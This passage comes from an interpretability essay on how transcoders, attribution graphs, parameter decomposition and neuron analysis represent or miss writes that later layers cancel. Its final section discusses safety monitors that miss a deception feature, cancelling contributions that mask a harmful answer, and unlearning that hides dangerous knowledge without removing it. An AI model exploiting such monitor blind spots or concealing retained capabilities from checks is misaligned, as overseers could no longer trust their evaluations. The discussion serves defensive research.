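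But the feature doesn't show whether the erasure responds to the write. Suppose that layer 5 of the real model erases everything along $v$, and an experimenter adds another $2v$ to the stream after layer 3. The real layer 5 then writes $-4v$, which leaves nothing along $v$. In the transcoder, the activation was already set at layer 3, so the feature still writes $-2v$ and leaves $2v$ behind. The transcoder matches the model on normal inputs but mispredicts the effect of this intervention.

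Per-layer transcoders would use two features to represent the same process. One writes $v$ at layer 3, and the other reads $v$ at layer 5 and writes $-v$. Adding more $v$ activates the second feature more strongly, as in the real model. A cross-layer transcoder could learn this pair too, but its training penalises active features, and one active feature can incur a smaller penalty than two. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder that reproduces a model's activations perfectly may not use the same mechanism.

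### Attribution graphs and inhibition

An *attribution graph* shows how the active features of a transcoder influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Each edge shows how much one feature adds to or subtracts from another's input, with the attention weights held fixed. If one active feature adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, the graph shows both. It ranks features by the absolute size of their influence, so the opposing contributions don't cancel.

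Cancellation within a single edge is harder to see, because each edge sums all the paths between two features through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a feature adds 5 to a later feature's input through the residual stream, while an attention head between them reads the same write and contributes −4.5. The edge is then 0.5, which is the correct net effect but doesn't show that the head removed most of the write. Erasure by attention heads, as in GELU-4L, could therefore look like a weak connection.

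Inhibition can also remove a feature from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe how, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph includes only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin". This works when researchers already suspect what is missing, but otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features. They might instead look for features that would become active if a single other feature were absent.

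Studying the connections between features across all prompts doesn't avoid the problem. Many of these connections are interference weights, and a natural way to filter those out is to discard connections between features that never occur together. But this would also discard any connection through which one feature always prevents another from firing, because those two features never occur together.

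The graphs also describe the transcoder more reliably than they describe the model. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in both the replacement model and the real one, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that the errors in size arise partly because the replacement model doesn't recalculate the normalisation divisor, which changes when a layer erases a large write.

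Many of the experiments that support these graphs also hold MLP outputs fixed. This makes direct connections almost certain to appear as predicted, and it partly overwrites the responses of the layers in between. The method is better for checking whether one feature can influence another than for finding out whether an intermediate layer normally cancels that influence.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

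*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler components, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. If a component can include weights from several layers, it could contain both the weights that write $v$ and those that erase it. If the method splits each weight matrix separately, the write and the erasure will be in different components, and researchers will have to group them afterwards.

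Whether the method detects cancellation depends on how it decides which components matter. If no component uses $v$ between the write and the erasure, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of components could discard both. The remaining components would reproduce the output but leave out part of what the network does. A stricter approach is to remove random subsets of the seemingly unnecessary components during training. Some subsets would include only the write or only the erasure, and the one left in place would disturb the output. GELU-4L would be a useful test because we already know which of its heads write and erase $v$.

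### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

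Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, an image model seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now says no later neuron reads the combination, so the network wasn't storing a car feature there.

Neurons have two advantages over dictionary features for studying cancellation. They are parts of the network, so there is no risk that a replacement model has learned a different mechanism. A gated neuron can also add either its write vector or the negative of that vector, which a dictionary would split into two unlinked entries. For example, the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe promotes the name by adding the negative of its write vector.

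Shone and Dunlap also found that the vector a neuron writes keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. If so, a later neuron that writes the opposite vector is probably removing the same concept. They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which would make these pairs of cancelling neurons easier to interpret.

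The J-lens is a technique for interpreting what a component writes to the residual stream. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, it multiplies a vector by a Jacobian and then applies the model's final normalisation and output step. The Jacobian estimates how a change in the stream affects its later state. If later layers completely reverse a write, the J-lens will show little or nothing for it, even if some component used the write before then.

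Features may not persist in the residual stream even when neurons are interpretable. One neuron could have the sole function of promoting "million", and a neuron in the next layer the sole function of cancelling that write. Cammarata's argument is about how concepts are divided among neurons, whereas layer correction is about what later layers do to the neurons' writes.

Models also use many neurons. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the loss increase within 2.9%. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's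 figure also leaves out an expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

Setting weak activations to zero may hide cancellation, just as ablating the writers and cancellers together in Pythia-410M hid their separate effects. A small rise in loss shows that the model doesn't need the weak activations as a group, but not that each one had little effect.

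The table compares how the methods represent a write and its reversal.

| Method | How it can represent both writes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder for the stream at one layer | It records only their sum | Both writes, if they cancel before that layer |
| Per-layer transcoders | As two connected features | Erasure by attention heads |
| Cross-layer transcoder | As one feature or two connected features | Whether the erasure responds to the write, and erasure by attention heads |
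| Attribution graph | As edges with opposite signs | Inactive features, and cancellation within an edge |
| Parameter decomposition | As one component across layers, or as several | Pairs of writes that the output doesn't need |
| Individual neurons | As neurons that write opposing vectors | Erasure by attention heads |

Per-layer transcoders and neurons are the clearest choices when one MLP reverses another, because they represent the two writes separately and can show that the second depends on the first. No method for MLPs fully explains L0H2 or L10H7, where the opposition comes from attention heads. For these cases, researchers still have to treat the heads as components and block the paths between them.

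### What this means for safety

Suppose a dictionary shows an active "deception" feature at layer 10 of a model. If layer 11 removes the feature before any component uses it, the feature has no effect on the answer, and treating it as a sign of deception would be a false alarm. An attention head in layer 11 could instead copy the feature to a later position before the MLP in the same layer erases it. A monitor that checked only the original position at layer 12 would then miss a feature that might still affect what the model writes later.

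A classifier can monitor for harmful text using a vector that reliably accompanies it, even if the vector is temporary or doesn't cause the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These tests measured only detection, so they don't show whether the model used the neurons to produce its answer.

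Small net effects are a more serious problem. If one set of components adds 6 to the logit of a harmful answer and another subtracts 6, their net contribution is zero. But if fine-tuning or an unusual prompt halved the second contribution, the logit would rise by 3. A safety test that measured only the answer, or the total contribution to its logit, would miss this.

There is evidence that models can keep what developers meant to remove. *Unlearning* is training intended to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding doesn't require opposing writes. In the experiment on toxic language in GPT-2 medium, training mostly reduced the input to the neurons responsible. In both cases, a small effect on the output is poor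 evidence that the underlying mechanism is gone.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on an incomplete understanding of a model. A more complete check for cancellation would measure the supporting and opposing contributions separately, then weaken each in turn. It would also repeat these steps on prompts designed to get around the model's safety training, since opposing contributions that work on ordinary prompts may not appear there.
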